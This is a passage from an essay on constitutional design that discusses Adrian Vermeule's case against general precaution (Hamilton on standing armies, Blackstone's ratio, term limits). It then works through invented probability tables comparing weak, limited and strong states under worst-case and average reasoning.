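*Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the book's next chapter, argues against making precaution the general rule. Some precautions are futile because nobody has a reason to enforce them when it matters. Opponents of the Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime because a ruler could use one to make himself a despot. Alexander Hamilton answered that Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had already been forced to raise troops against insurrections, and that a government in real danger would evade or ignore the ban. In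 the formulas, such a ban doesn't raise the chance that a citizen keeps her freedom under a despot, just as an unenforced right doesn't protect Henry from his master.

Other precautions work but increase a different danger. A country without an army is safer from its own generals but more exposed to invaders. Similarly, courts convict people only if their guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, which reduces harm by the state but increases harm by private individuals. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Vermeule points out that the usual arguments for this rule leave out what the guilty might do next. If each of the ten has a 15% chance of seriously injuring someone (an invented figure), an average of 1.5 other people are seriously injured for each innocent person spared prison.

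A precaution can increase the danger it is meant to prevent. Hamilton warned that weak governments have to exceed their powers in a crisis, and that Rome had been forced to create dictators. In a modern version of the argument, so many people can block legislation that a country can't pass urgent reforms, and its citizens eventually welcome a strongman who promises to remove the obstacles. Vermeule cites evidence from Latin America but admits that other scholars dispute it. He also cites research estimating a roughly one in eight chance that executive term limits increase the risk of a coup, which implies that they usually don't backfire in this way.

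Vermeule concludes that designers should weigh every relevant risk and accept some abuse of power to have a government that can act. This is the average measure applied to constitutions. It may still justify strict precautions if the danger is great enough. One reply is that people in power will underestimate the danger they pose, so designers should err towards restraint. Vermeule answers that there are biases on every side, including exaggerated fear of the government. In a review of the book, the law professor Jonathan Turley is highly sceptical of both its main claims: that constitutional rulemaking is best understood as a way to manage political risks, and that weighing all the risks flexibly is the best way to do it.

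### Guarding against several agents at once

A minimum taken over officials alone misses the danger from private individuals. Suppose a country can choose a weak, limited or strong state. The table gives a citizen's chance of getting through the year without serious harm if officials, her neighbours or both have their worst dispositions. (The figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the two dangers are independent.)

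| State | Only officials hostile | Only neighbours hostile | Both hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Limited | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Someone who fears only officials will choose the weak state, and someone who fears only neighbours will choose the strong one. If the set includes the dispositions of both, the last column gives each state's minimum, and the limited state is best. Vermeule's objection therefore applies to precautions that consider one agent at a time, but not to a minimum taken over all of them. The guard with two sites had the same problem, since protecting only one left the other open.

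The average can still favour a different state. Suppose officials are hostile with probability 0.02 and neighbours with probability 0.10, and a citizen is safe if neither group is hostile. Her average chance of being safe is about 0.919 in the weak state, 0.966 in the limited one and 0.979 in the strong one. If officials are hostile with probability 0.20 instead, the averages are about 0.911, 0.931 and 0.836, so the limited state is best. A designer who can't tell which probability is right for officials has some reason to choose the limited state, because its average is the best or close to it in both cases and its worst case is much better than the others'.

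But the minimum becomes less useful as the set of agents grows. If a citizen depended on ten agents and had a 0.8 chance of escaping each one's worst disposition, her chance of escaping all ten at their worst would be about 0.11 (0.8¹⁰). Few designers would plan for the army, the courts, the banks and the neighbours all being hostile to her at once.

They could instead assume that only one agent turns hostile at a time. The scores in the table would then be 0.20, 0.70 and 0.20, and adding an agent would lower a score only if it was more dangerous than those already in the set. But this assumes that hostile agents rarely act together, which is itself a judgement about probability. It would be a poor assumption in a town where the police chief works for the local gang.
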